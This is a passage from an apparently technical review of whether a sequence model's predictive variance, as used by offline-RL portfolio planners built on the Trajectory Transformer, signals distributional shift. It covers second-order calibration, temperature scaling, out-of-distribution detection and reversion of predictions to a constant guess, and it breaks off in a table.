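Calibration does not solve this problem. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a calibrated model that predicts a 50% chance of heads. The coin may be fair, or the model may give the same prediction for two coins with opposite biases. Suppose one coin lands heads 90% of the time, the other 10%, and both are equally common. Half of all tosses come up heads, so the 50% prediction is calibrated, but it is wrong by 40 percentage points for each coin.

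Johnson and colleagues define a stricter property that distinguishes these cases. Let $\Phi(x)$ be the information about an input $x$ that the model uses, so that inputs with the same $\Phi$ form a group. Ordinary calibration requires the predicted probability to equal the average true probability in the group. A model is second-order calibrated if it also outputs the covariance of the true probabilities within the group:

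$$\hat p(y \mid x) = \mathrm{E}\big[p(y \mid X) \mid \Phi(X) = \Phi(x)\big],$$

$$\hat\Sigma(x)_{y,y'} = \mathrm{Cov}\big[p(y \mid X),\, p(y' \mid X) \mid \Phi(X) = \Phi(x)\big].$$

For the probability of heads alone, the covariance is a variance, which is 0 for the fair coin and $0.4^2 = 0.16$ for the two biased coins.

The true probabilities never appear in the data, but Johnson and colleagues prove that pairs of outcomes can replace them. If a model makes calibrated predictions of two independent outcomes for the same input, then its prediction for a single outcome, together with

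$$\hat\Sigma(x)_{y_1,y_2} = \hat p(y_1, y_2 \mid x) - \hat p(y_1 \mid x)\, \hat p(y_2 \mid x),$$

is second-order calibrated. For a fair coin tossed twice, the probability of two heads is 0.25, and $0.25 - 0.5^2 = 0$. For a coin that may have either bias, it is $(0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 0.41$, and $0.41 - 0.5^2 = 0.16$, as required. The title of the paper refers to the same effect: seeing the first toss raises the predicted chance of heads on the second from 0.5 to 0.82 if the model lacks information about the coin, but does not help if the coin is fair.

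With one outcome per input, the data look the same whether each input is ambiguous or the model gives one prediction to a mix of clear cases. Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, illustrate this with X-rays for which a model gives a 50% chance that the patient needs a cast. The scans may all be ambiguous, or half may clearly show that a cast is needed and the other half that it is not. With a single label per scan, half the labels are positive either way. With two independent labels per scan, ambiguous scans produce all four combinations equally often, while clear scans produce only matching pairs. Ahdritz and colleagues extend the method to any number of labels per input, but note that repeated labels are impossible for some data, such as health outcomes, which occur only once per patient.

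Logged robot runs have the same limitation. State readings are continuous, so a robot almost never returns to exactly the same state, and each recorded state comes with one reward-to-go. An engineer with a simulator could get a pair of rewards-to-go by restarting the behaviour policy twice from each state, but the offline setting rules this out. Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues (2026) show in *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration* that $n$ such pairs are enough to estimate a model's second-order calibration error to within about $1/\sqrt{n}$, up to a logarithmic factor. Their method first adds a little noise to the model's outputs. Without this or similar smoothing, the worst-case error of the estimate may not shrink as the number of pairs grows.

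Johnson and colleagues also tested how well the variance of one ordinary network's predictions estimates its error. They used CIFAR-10H, a set of small photographs each labelled by more than 50 people, and had models predict the share of people who would choose each label. In the simplest method, they trained one network and used $\hat p(1 - \hat p)$, the variance of its prediction for each label, to estimate the squared error in $\hat p$. In the harder version of the task, they added classes and scrambled the centres of the images.

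| Method | Estimated error | Actual error | Estimated error, harder task | Actual error, harder task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of one network | 0.142 | 0.065 | 0.682 | 0.161 |
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Best pair-trained network | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The single network's variance was more than twice its error on the original task and more than four times its error on the harder one. The variance rose when the task became harder, but much of the rise probably came from genuine disagreement about the labels, which the extra classes increased. The ensemble's estimate, by contrast, stayed at 0.014 while its error nearly tripled.

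These test images came from the same source as the training images. The pair theorem's guarantee likewise applies only to inputs from the training distribution. In another experiment, Johnson and colleagues trained a transformer on pairs of statements about the digits of π and calculated a confidence score that cannot exceed 1 if the model is calibrated. The score occasionally reached 10,000 or more, usually when the statement was malformed and unlike the training data.

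### Why a different loss function does not help

A network could instead output its epistemic uncertainty directly, as a distribution over possible probabilities. For a coin, it might give equal weight to a 0.9 and a 0.1 probability of heads. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) shows that the loss functions other researchers had proposed for training these networks do not reward a network for outputting its actual epistemic uncertainty.

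The simplest of these losses averages the ordinary loss over the reported distribution. Suppose the network cannot tell which of the two biased coins it faces. A report that reflects this uncertainty puts half its weight on each bias, and its average log-loss is $-\tfrac{1}{2}(\ln 0.9 + \ln 0.1) \approx 1.20$ whichever side comes up. A report that puts all its weight on a bias of 0.5 has a loss of $-\ln 0.5 \approx 0.69$. Training therefore favours the second report, although its certainty is false. Bengs and colleagues prove that the report with the lowest loss always puts all its weight on a single value, even after only a few tosses.

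Some methods penalize reports that depart from a uniform distribution, with a strength $\lambda$ that the user chooses. Bengs and colleagues simulated tosses of a fair coin and measured the entropy of the best report, which ranges from 0 for certainty to 9.97 for a uniform distribution. After ten tosses, the entropy was 0 with $\lambda = 0.00001$, 7.4 with $\lambda = 0.1$ and 9.96 with $\lambda = 10$. With $\lambda = 10$ it was still 4.87 after 100,000 tosses, when almost no doubt about the coin's bias should have remained. The results after 100,000 tosses were nearly the same for a coin that landed heads 5% of the time, so the reported uncertainty depended mainly on $\lambda$ and the number of tosses.

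Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, generalise the result to classification and regression. They prove that no loss function meeting certain broad conditions makes the honest report optimal, though they acknowledge that the conditions do not cover every loss. They explain that this is because the network reports a distribution over probabilities, while the data contain only individual outcomes. They conclude that learning about epistemic uncertainty requires a prior, an assumption made before seeing the data. The pair theorem is consistent with this, because it uses two outcomes per input and estimates only a covariance. Adding another output to the planners and training it on the same logs would therefore probably not separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

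### A false alarm and a missed alarm

A medium-expert dataset can produce high variance without any distributional shift. Suppose that both policies often pass through the same state. From there the medium policy earns a reward-to-go of about 30 and the expert about 90, each with a standard deviation of 5. If half of the recorded visits come from each policy, an accurate model predicts two peaks with a mean of 60 and a variance of

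$$5^2 + 30^2 = 925.$$

Almost all of this comes from the difference between the policies.

Now suppose the planner can instead enter a state that only the medium policy visited, where the model predicts a mean of 30 and a variance of 25. If the planner subtracts $\delta$ times the variance from the mean, it prefers this state whenever $\delta$ exceeds 1/30. The penalty then leads the planner to copy the medium policy and give up a state from which the expert earns 90, even though both states are equally familiar.

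Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2023) argue in *One Risk to Rule Them All* that an agent in a safety-critical setting should avoid a likely bad outcome whether the cause is a poor model or an unpredictable environment. Their method therefore penalises both epistemic uncertainty, which it detects with an ensemble, and aleatoric uncertainty. This makes sense for a familiar action that sometimes causes a fall. The argument does not extend to the mixed dataset, because the variance there reflects which of two policies took over after the recorded visit. The agent will choose its own actions from that point, so it does not have to accept the difference between the policies as a risk.

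The opposite error is a narrow prediction that is wrong. Suppose a model of a running robot uses two bins for the reward-to-go, 0 for a fall and 90 for a completed run. In the data, the robot fell less often on faster runs because they came from a better policy, and the model has learned to set the logit for 90 above the logit for 0 by the speed in metres per second. At 2 metres per second, the highest speed in the data, the probability of a completed run is 0.88 and the variance is 850. At 5 metres per second, the same rule gives a probability of 0.993, a mean of 89.4 and a variance of 54. If the real robot always falls at that speed, the model overestimates the return by 89.4, while its predictive variance is about one sixteenth of its value at 2 metres per second.

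The training loss allows this because it does not depend on the logit gap at 5 metres per second. Another model could match all the data and have a gap of −5 at that speed, which gives a mean of 0.6. Averaging the two models would give a within-model variance of 54 and a between-model variance of 1,971. A planner with only the first model could compute only the within-model variance of 54. Only experiments can show how often real networks extrapolate in this way.

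### What the model can infer from its context

So far the network has represented one fixed model of one environment. Dai, Tomasi and Ghiassian (2024), in *In-Context Exploration-Exploitation for Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a sequence model trained over many tasks can represent more than this. Let $\theta$ now stand for the task that produced a particular sequence, and let $h_t$ be the part of the sequence seen so far. The correct prediction for the next outcome $y_t$, given the input $x_t$, is an average over the tasks that might have produced that history:

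$$p(y_t \mid x_t, h_t) = \int p(y_t \mid x_t, h_t, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid h_t)\, d\theta.$$

With enough data and a large enough network, ordinary next-token training brings the model's output close to this average. The spread of the softmax then includes epistemic uncertainty about the current task, which shrinks as the history provides more information about the task.

For example, suppose a model learns from toss sequences of many coins, with biases spread evenly between 0 and 1. For a new coin, it predicts heads with probability 0.5, which gives a variance of 0.25. After eight heads in a row, the correct prediction is 0.9 and the variance falls to 0.09, because the tosses have provided information about the coin. After four heads and four tails, the prediction is again 0.5 and the variance again 0.25, even though the variance in the estimated bias has fallen from 0.083 to 0.023. The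 total variance therefore reflects changes in epistemic uncertainty only in some cases.

Dai and colleagues used this kind of uncertainty to guide a search for the minimum of an unknown function, and their model did as well as a method based on Gaussian processes, a standard statistical tool for such searches. But this tested exploration, where an agent can correct its mistakes. Levine and colleagues noted that offline learning requires better uncertainty estimates.

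A sequence model can separate the two kinds of uncertainty if it predicts many steps. Ye and Namkoong (2024), in *Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts*, measure epistemic uncertainty by the variation in simulated future observations. In the coin example, the model would generate a long series of tosses, feeding each one back into its context, and repeat this many times. Chance averages out within each long series, so the share of heads varies between series only because of uncertainty about the bias. In the measurement example of Mittal and colleagues, the variance of the series average approaches $\sigma_t^2$ as the series gets longer, and the contribution of the noise $\tau^2$ shrinks to zero.

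The method requires the observations to be exchangeable, meaning that their order does not affect their joint probability, as with coin tosses. Successive states of a robot are not exchangeable. Jayasekera, Si and colleagues (2025) report in *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* that language models often violate exchangeability even when given examples whose order should not matter. They average predictions over shuffled examples to reduce the problem, then use extra queries to calculate a lower bound on the epistemic uncertainty.

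Dai and colleagues' argument offers little support for using predictive variance as a sign of shift in the benchmark planners. All runs in a D4RL locomotion dataset use the same robot and physics, and the main hidden difference between runs is which policy was acting. A Trajectory Transformer's predictions can therefore reflect uncertainty about the policy, which causes the false alarm in the mixed dataset. Dai and colleagues also state that the predictive distribution leaves out uncertainty about hyper-parameters, the quantities that govern how tasks vary. By the same reasoning, it leaves out uncertainty about physics that every training run shares, including how the robot would behave in states that no run reached.

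### False certainty from the model's own actions

Learning from context can also make a prediction too narrow. In *Shaking the foundations* (2021), Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues describe a game with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert has been told which box holds the prize and always opens it. A model learns from records that show only the expert's choices and the results, so the opened box always contains the prize. If the model then picks a box at random and treats that choice as if the expert had made it, it predicts the prize with certainty, although the correct probability is one half.

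Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion. The expert knew where the prize was, so the expert's choice is evidence of its location, but the model's own choice is not. The remedy is to treat the model's actions as interventions, so that the model updates its prediction only on their results, not on the fact that it chose them.

Their second example is a game with five slot machines. The best one pays out with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. A recorded expert chooses the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. A model that imitates the expert treats each of its own choices as evidence about which machine is best. Choosing a machine multiplies the odds that it is the best, relative to any other machine, by 6, while a failure to pay multiplies them by only 1/3. Together, a choice and a loss double the odds, so the model becomes more confident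 in a machine each time it plays and loses. In one run, the imitating model chose the same wrong machine in 19 of 20 rounds and won five times. It settled on a wrong machine in two of its three runs, while a model that treated its actions as interventions ended mostly on the best machine in all three of its runs.

A planner that uses the Trajectory Transformer feeds simulated actions back into the context as if they came from the records. In the mixed dataset, suppose the sampled actions are 19 times as likely under the expert policy as under the medium policy. The probability of the expert rises from 0.5 to 0.95, the mean reward-to-go rises from 60 to 87, and the variance falls from 925 to 196, although the agent has observed nothing new about the environment. The prediction may still be reasonable if the agent keeps acting like the expert, but the fall in variance does not show that the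 model is more accurate for this plan.

Ortega and colleagues add that the effect is small when the observations already contain the information the expert used. This probably limits the effect in simulated locomotion, where the model receives the robot's full state. Medical records are less complete. Suppose physicians gave a strong drug only to patients who looked robust, but the records do not mention how patients looked. A model trained on these records may predict recovery with near certainty whenever its own plan includes the drug, even for a frail patient, and training it on more records of the same kind would not correct the prediction.

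## Calibration studies: the evidence cited for the proxy

Elbaz and colleagues (2022) and Elbaz and Salzman (2025) cite only one paper to support the link between predictive variance and distributional shift in their portfolio planners. They cite *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers* (Desai and Durrett, 2020) as evidence that transformers are well calibrated after temperature scaling, and say that they use temperature scaling too.

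The citation would support the proxy if calibration held on unfamiliar inputs. If a model is right less often on such inputs and its probabilities still match the observed frequencies, its average confidence must be lower there, so its predictions must be less concentrated on average. Calibration on familiar inputs alone does not guarantee this.

### What Desai and Durrett measured

Desai and Durrett tested BERT and RoBERTa, two transformers of 110 million parameters each, pretrained on large text corpora. They fine-tuned each model on three tasks. Natural language inference means classifying whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Paraphrase detection means classifying whether two sentences have the same meaning. The commonsense reasoning task is to select the most plausible of four continuations of a sentence.

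Each task has an in-domain test set, drawn from the same dataset as the training examples, and an out-of-domain test set from a different dataset. For natural language inference, the models were trained on SNLI, and the out-of-domain test set was MNLI, which covers other kinds of writing. For paraphrase detection, they were trained on Quora questions and tested out of domain on tweets. For commonsense reasoning, they were trained on SWAG and tested out of domain on HellaSWAG, an adversarial dataset that exploits the statistical biases of pretrained models.

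The score is the expected calibration error (ECE). With the $n$ predictions sorted into ten groups by confidence, and $b_k$ of them in group $k$, it is

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_k \frac{b_k}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(k) - \mathrm{conf}(k)\big|,$$

where $\mathrm{acc}(k)$ is the share of correct answers in the group and $\mathrm{conf}(k)$ the average probability of the model's top answer. The table gives the results for RoBERTa, with accuracy in per cent and errors in percentage points.

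| Test set | Accuracy | ECE, unscaled | ECE, scaled | ECE, label smoothing | Best temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (in-domain) | 91.2 | 1.93 | 0.84 | 6.38 | 1.16 |
| MNLI (out-of-domain) | 78.8 | 3.62 | 1.46 | 4.50 | 1.25 |
| Quora (in-domain) | 91.1 | 2.33 | 0.88 | 6.11 | 1.39 |
| Twitter (out-of-domain) | 86.7 | 9.55 | 7.86 | 8.91 | 2.79 |
| SWAG (in-domain) | 82.5 | 1.76 | 0.76 | 8.81 | 1.10 |
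| HellaSWAG (out-of-domain) | 41.7 | 11.93 | 11.22 | 2.14 | 2.77 |

Fitting a temperature on in-domain data reduced RoBERTa's calibration error to between 0.76 and 0.88 on the in-domain test sets, but left errors of 1.46, 7.86 and 11.22 on the three out-of-domain sets. It slightly raised BERT's error on HellaSWAG, from 12.62 to 12.83.

The last column shows why. HellaSWAG needs a temperature of 2.77, whereas SWAG needs 1.10. If the logit of the top answer exceeds that of a single alternative by 3, a temperature of 1.10 gives the top answer a probability of 0.94, and a temperature of 2.77 gives it 0.75. Finding the value of 2.77 requires labelled examples from HellaSWAG, the unfamiliar dataset. An offline planner has no equivalent examples, because it has no recorded outcomes for states missing from its data.

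Label smoothing did far better on HellaSWAG. It trains the model to give the correct answer a probability of 0.9 instead of 1, with the remaining 0.1 shared among the wrong answers. Without any scaling, it cut RoBERTa's calibration error on HellaSWAG from 11.93 to 2.14 but raised it on SWAG from 1.76 to 8.81. Smoothing discourages high confidence on every input, which helps where a model is overconfident and hurts where its confidence is about right. A low error on an unfamiliar dataset can therefore result from lower confidence on all inputs, even if the model doesn't detect that these inputs are unfamiliar.

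The figures give some indirect support for the proxy. Over a whole test set, average confidence cannot differ from accuracy by more than the ECE. Unscaled RoBERTa's average confidence was therefore at least 80.7% on SWAG and at most 53.6% on HellaSWAG, a drop of at least 27 points. It fell by at least 6.9 points from SNLI to MNLI, but may not have fallen at all from Quora to Twitter. On HellaSWAG, confidence probably fell less than accuracy did, and both drops may reflect harder questions as much as unfamiliar ones. These are also averages over thousands of inputs, while a planner has to judge one plan at a time.

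Desai and Durrett describe explicit detection of out-of-domain examples as a separate line of work, and prefer calibration because it does not require a sharp border between domains. Their score, the ECE, also ignores how the probability outside the top answer is distributed, which largely determines the variance. Suppose a model gives a return of 90 a probability of 0.6. The variance is 0.24 if the other 0.4 is on 89 and 1,944 if it is on 0, but the ECE treats the two predictions alike.

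These models also differ from the planners' model in their pretraining. Desai and Durrett compared BERT and RoBERTa with two smaller networks in which only the word vectors were pretrained. On HellaSWAG the smaller networks had calibration errors of 19.57 and 40.37, against 11.93 for RoBERTa, and on MNLI they had 12.78 and 8.79, against 3.62. On the Twitter data pretraining brought no clear advantage. Desai and Durrett attribute the better calibration to robust pretraining, and tweets or MNLI passages probably resemble text used in that pretraining. The Trajectory Transformer has had no comparable exposure to other robots or motions, because its weights start from random values and it learns only from the recorded runs. Its released weights are labelled "pretrained", but this only means that users can download them already trained, one set for each D4RL dataset.

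### The temperature of the Trajectory Transformer

Temperature scaling happens after training, so the planners could add it without changing the weights they reuse. Neither planner paper reports the temperature or the data used to fit it.

The code that Janner and colleagues released, *trajectory transformer*, divides the logits by a temperature before computing any probability. The temperature defaults to 1, which leaves the logits unchanged, and the planning routine never passes another value. The training script does not fit a temperature, and it passes the full dataset to the trainer without holding out any runs to fit one. *Beam Search Hyperparameters*, the list of search settings published with the model, does not include a temperature.

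Elbaz and his co-authors may have fitted a temperature in their code. If so, anyone reproducing the penalty would need its value. In the earlier example of the robot running at 2 metres per second, the variance was 850 without scaling. A temperature of 2 would raise it to 1,593, so the same risk aversion $\delta$ would multiply a variance almost twice as large.

Elbaz and colleagues list their reliance on temperature scaling among the open questions in the 2022 paper and suggest that Bayesian methods might give better uncertainty estimates.

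### Calibration as the shift grows

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, a year before the study that the planners cite, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested whether networks stay calibrated under shifts of controlled size. They trained networks on two photograph collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, then distorted the test images in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five levels of intensity. They also used Criteo, a set of 37 million advertising records, to train networks to predict whether a user will click. For this dataset, they created the shift by replacing a growing share of the categorical entries with random ones. They always set the temperature using undistorted validation data.

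The table shows the calibration error, in percentage points, across all shifted versions of each dataset.

| Dataset | Statistic | One network | One network, scaled | Ensemble of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Median | 12.7 | 4.9 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | Upper quartile | 28.8 | 18.0 | 11.0 |
| ImageNet | Median | 10.2 | 7.2 | 3.2 |
| ImageNet | Upper quartile | 16.4 | 12.9 | 5.3 |
| Criteo | Median | 9.7 | 11.3 | 10.0 |
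| Criteo | Upper quartile | 13.5 | 14.9 | 14.1 |

Temperature scaling helped on mildly distorted photographs but lost much of its effect on severely distorted ones. On the advertising data, calibration was worse with temperature scaling than without it. Ovadia and colleagues concluded that good calibration on familiar data does not usually carry over to shifted data, and that every method they tried gave worse uncertainty estimates as the shift grew.

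Ensembles were best calibrated under shift on the photographs. Their extra size does not explain this, because doubling the filters in a single network did not improve its calibration under medium or strong shift. The result fits the law of total variance, because an ensemble's averaged prediction includes the variance between models. Ensembles did not have this advantage in calibration error on Criteo, so it depends on the data.

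These networks classify images and clicks, and none is a transformer trained on robot runs. But like the Trajectory Transformer, they were trained on their task from scratch, and in that respect they resemble it more than BERT and RoBERTa do.

Training a model for reward can damage calibration as well. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) used GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, to train the language model Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems, with a reward for correct answers. During training, the model's average confidence on problems from the 2024 AIME competition rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. A version of the ECE that counts only the groups in which confidence exceeds accuracy rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

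Ma and colleagues attribute the effect to the objective, which is highest when the model puts all its probability on a single correct response. Because a network's outputs change continuously with its inputs, nearby inputs get almost the same confidence, even where the response is no longer correct. They infer that such models will make confident errors under distributional shift, but they did not test this with shifted data. Their remedy has the model state its confidence after its answer and rewards the two separately. Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, it reduced the ECE from the original model's 0.435 to 0.128 and matched the accuracy of ordinary GRPO.

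The Trajectory Transformer learns by next-token prediction, which does not reward certainty in this way, so the finding is not evidence against the current planners. It would matter if someone followed Elbaz and Salzman's suggestion to combine their search with better training methods and chose one that trains the model to earn reward.

### Calibration and detection

A model can have zero calibration error and still give a narrow prediction for every unfamiliar input. Suppose a robot's return is 90 if it completes a run and 0 if it falls, and a test set contains 1,000 inputs of three kinds.

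| Inputs | Number | Predicted chance of completing the run | Runs completed | Predictive variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, uncertain outcome | 900 | 0.80 | 720 | 1,296 |
| Familiar, safe | 95 | 0.95 | 95 | 385 |
| Unfamiliar | 5 | 0.95 | 0 | 385 |

Exactly 80% of the 900 inputs with a confidence of 0.80 end in a completed run, as do exactly 95% of the 100 inputs with a confidence of 0.95. The model's ECE is therefore zero, yet its predictions are wrong for all five unfamiliar inputs, whose variance is less than a third of that of most familiar inputs. A planner that penalises variance would favour these five. Second-order calibration could reveal that the group of 100 is a mixture, but not which five inputs to avoid.

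Planning makes this worse because the planner chooses the inputs. If its search finds the same 95 safe plans but 50 unfamiliar plans of this kind instead of five, only 66% of the plans with a confidence of 0.95 succeed. This happens even though the model is unchanged and was perfectly calibrated on the recorded data.

A model that predicted a completed run with probability 0.815 for all 1,000 inputs would also have an ECE of zero, but its variances would all be equal and would tell a planner nothing. Ovadia and colleagues guard against such cases by also reporting the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the outcomes, which splits into three terms:

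$$\text{Brier score} = \text{uncertainty} - \text{resolution} + \text{reliability}.$$

Uncertainty depends only on how mixed the outcomes are overall. Reliability measures calibration error, and resolution measures how far individual predictions depart from the overall frequencies. A planner needs resolution to compare plans, but predictions can be well calibrated without having any resolution.

In *Re-Examining Calibration*, Si, Min and colleagues (2022) trained a question-answering system, which looks up passages in Wikipedia and extracts an answer, on Natural Questions. They then applied it to three other question datasets. On one of these, HotpotQA, temperature scaling cut the ECE from 41.0 to 12.5. But after scaling, every confidence lay between 0.1 and 0.5, and right and wrong answers had similar confidence. Overconfident and underconfident predictions also fell into the same confidence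 bins, where their errors cancelled out.

Si and colleagues proposed a score without groups, MacroCE, which gives equal weight to right and wrong answers. If $\bar c_{\text{right}}$ and $\bar c_{\text{wrong}}$ are the average confidences on each, then

$$\mathrm{MacroCE} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1 - \bar c_{\text{right}}) + \bar c_{\text{wrong}}\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[1 - (\bar c_{\text{right}} - \bar c_{\text{wrong}})\big].$$

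A model with the same confidence on every answer has a MacroCE of 50 on a scale of 0 to 100, whatever that confidence is. On HotpotQA, scaling moved MacroCE from 45.7 to 45.5. By the formula, the system was on average only about 9 points more confident when it was right than when it was wrong, both before and after scaling. In another version of the system, tested on SQuAD, scaling cut ECE from 62.7 to 13.5 but made MacroCE worse, from 41.4 to 43.9.

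A high MacroCE shows that a large fall in ECE can leave right and wrong answers about as hard to tell apart as before. It does not prove that confidence ranks answers badly, because scaling can bring the confidences closer together without changing their order much. Si and colleagues instead recommend checking whether an answer stays the same across several copies of the model saved during training, a method that improved MacroCE on both familiar and unfamiliar datasets. Like ensemble disagreement, this method uses several sets of weights, whereas the portfolio planners use one.

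## Experiments on unfamiliar inputs: does the softmax spread out?

A more direct test than calibration is to train a network on one dataset, give it inputs from another, and check whether its softmax output spreads out. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) ran such tests on images, text and speech in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. They scored each input by the network's confidence, the highest probability in its softmax output. Confidence tended to be lower on OOD inputs, just as RoBERTa's average confidence was lower on HellaSWAG than on SWAG.

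They measured detection by the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen familiar input gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen OOD input. A score that is no better than chance has an AUROC of 50%, and a perfect score has 100%.

| Training data | OOD inputs | AUROC (%) | Mean confidence on OOD inputs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs of objects) | Photographs of scenes | 95 | 72 |
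| CIFAR-100 (the same, with 100 classes) | Photographs of scenes | 91 | 56 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | Typeface characters | 85 | 92 |
| MNIST | Random noise | 90 | 91 |
| Film reviews | Product reviews | 95 | 62 |
| Newspaper text | Tweets | 80 | 81 |
| Newspaper text | Weblogs | 61 | 93 |

Ranking inputs by confidence was more informative than the confidence values themselves. The digit classifier had an average confidence of 91% on pure noise, but its confidence on real digits was usually higher, so the score still separated noise from digits fairly well. A planner that subtracts a multiple of the variance depends on the size of the variance as well as the ranking, so a small rise in variance may not change its choice.

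Detection was weakest on the weblogs, which are closer in style to newspaper text than tweets are. A plan drifts away from the data one step at a time, so its first unfamiliar states probably differ only slightly from the data, more like the weblogs than the noise. Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried a score similar to entropy and got closely matching results. They could not have tested variance, because categories such as "cat" and "truck" have no numerical values.

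### When confidence grows with distance

A theorem in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018), however, suggests that the softmax can stay concentrated on unfamiliar inputs. The theorem concerns networks that use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region its logits for an input $x$ are $Vx + a$ for some matrix $V$ and vector $a$.

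Now multiply an input $x$ by a growing number $\alpha$. Beyond some point $\alpha x$ stays in a single region for good, and the gap between the logits of classes $i$ and $j$ is

$$\alpha\,(V_i - V_j)\,x + (a_i - a_j).$$

The gap between the largest logit and the others grows in proportion to $\alpha$, so the largest logit's softmax probability approaches 1. The earlier example of the robot running at 5 metres per second was a one-dimensional case of this. Temperature scaling does not prevent it, because at any fixed temperature a large enough $\alpha$ still pushes the probability close to 1.

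The theorem requires the network to be piecewise affine, as described above, and no region may have a matrix $V$ with two identical rows. Hein and colleagues consider the
second condition very weak for a normally trained network. The input must also be free to grow without limit, and the result then holds for almost every direction. Hein and colleagues point out that the theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixel values are bounded.

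It does not directly apply to the Trajectory Transformer either, because the bins keep every reading in a simulated plan within the recorded range. Transformers also contain attention and normalisation layers, which are not piecewise affine.

GELU, the smooth activation function standard in transformers, does not provide the same protection. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained 15 small GELU networks to reproduce $x^2$ on a short interval. Outside the interval, 14 of them had outputs that grew without limit in both directions. If logits grew this way at different rates, a softmax would increasingly concentrate its probability on one option.

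### Reversion to the best constant guess

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, propose that lower confidence on OOD inputs is one case of a general tendency. They hypothesise that as inputs with many dimensions become less like the training data, a network's predictions approach the best constant guess. This is the prediction with the lowest average training loss for a network that ignores its input:

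$$f^*_{\text{constant}} = \arg\min_f \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}(f, y_i),$$

where $y_i$ are the training labels and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss. For the log-probability loss, the best constant guess is the distribution of labels in the training data. For squared error it is the average label. If a network outputs the mean and variance of a normal distribution, it is the mean and variance of all the training labels.

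Kang and colleagues tested the hypothesis with all three losses on eight datasets. Seven contain images, and their shifts include added noise, sketches in place of photographs, unseen subclasses of familiar classes, and skin lesions of patients from another country. The eighth contains Amazon reviews, and its shift is to reviews by new users.

To measure the shift, they trained a simple classifier to tell the training data from the test data. The shift score is the average probability that this classifier gives to the correct answer on the test data. It is 0.5 if the classifier cannot separate the two datasets and 1 if it separates them perfectly. For networks trained on squared error, they also used squared error to measure the distance between the network's predictions and the best constant guess. For the other networks, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the difference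 between two probability distributions.

The distance shrank as the shift score rose, fairly consistently across datasets and losses. In the networks that output a normal distribution, the predicted variance increased with the shift. This result is the most relevant to predictive variance, and it also rules out the explanation that unfamiliar inputs make every output smaller.

Both measures are averages over whole datasets, so they do not show how often an individual prediction fails to revert. Kang and colleagues add that the distance is informative only if the datasets have similar mixes of labels. The shift score can also be high for a test set that contains only one familiar kind of input, which the network may handle well.

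Kang and colleagues attribute reversion to a weakening of the signal inside the network. Each layer multiplies its incoming features by a weight matrix and adds a bias that does not depend on the input. In their digit and photograph classifiers, the weight matrices responded strongly to a few directions, and the features of training inputs lay largely along them. The features of rotated or noisy inputs lay less along those directions, so the signal weakened, especially in later layers, and the biases dominated the output. When they set the features at a late layer to zero, leaving only the biases, the output was close to the best constant guess. Networks with layer normalisation, which transformers also use, showed similar trends.

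A proof for simplified ReLU networks with two classes supports part of this account by showing that the signal from unfamiliar inputs can easily collapse in deep networks. The remaining bias matches the best constant guess only if the training points nearest the decision boundary have the same mix of labels as the whole dataset.

The proof also limits inputs to a ball of radius 1, so it does not cover the unlimited scaling in Hein and colleagues' theorem. In these simplified networks, doubling the input doubles the signal, so a large enough input can restore a weak signal. Rocha and colleagues similarly reconcile the two results by explaining that predictions diverge in networks with unbounded outputs and no normalisation, and revert in the settings that Kang and colleagues studied. They add that a softmax output cannot diverge, which is true of the probabilities, but a softmax can still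 put nearly all its probability on the wrong bin.

Kang and colleagues report two exceptions. In the first, they altered images of digits with a standard adversarial attack, which changes an input in the direction that most increases the network's loss. The altered images were further from the training data than the originals, but the network's internal signals were stronger and its predictions were further from the best constant guess. The second exception was a network that estimates age from photographs of faces. Blurring the images moved its predictions toward the best constant guess, but adding speckled noise moved them away from it. Kang and colleagues suggest that the network may have treated the uneven texture as wrinkles, since it predicted higher ages.

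### What reversion would mean for predicted returns

These experiments did not test predicted distributions of returns, so applying their results to a planner is an inference. If half the runs in a dataset have returns near 30 and half near 110, a prediction that fully reverts to the dataset's distribution has a mean of about 70 and a standard deviation of about 40, which is a variance of about 1,600.

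The dataset and the alternative plans then determine whether a variance penalty rejects the plan. The table compares a fully reverted plan with a familiar one whose prediction is accurate. The score is the mean minus 0.03 times the variance, and the first three rows treat the returns as exactly 30 or 110.

| Returns in the dataset | Reverted plan: mean, variance, score | Familiar plan: mean, variance, score | Choice by mean | Choice by score |
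|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half 30, half 110 | 70, 1,600, 22.0 | 30, 0, 30.0 | Reverted | Familiar |
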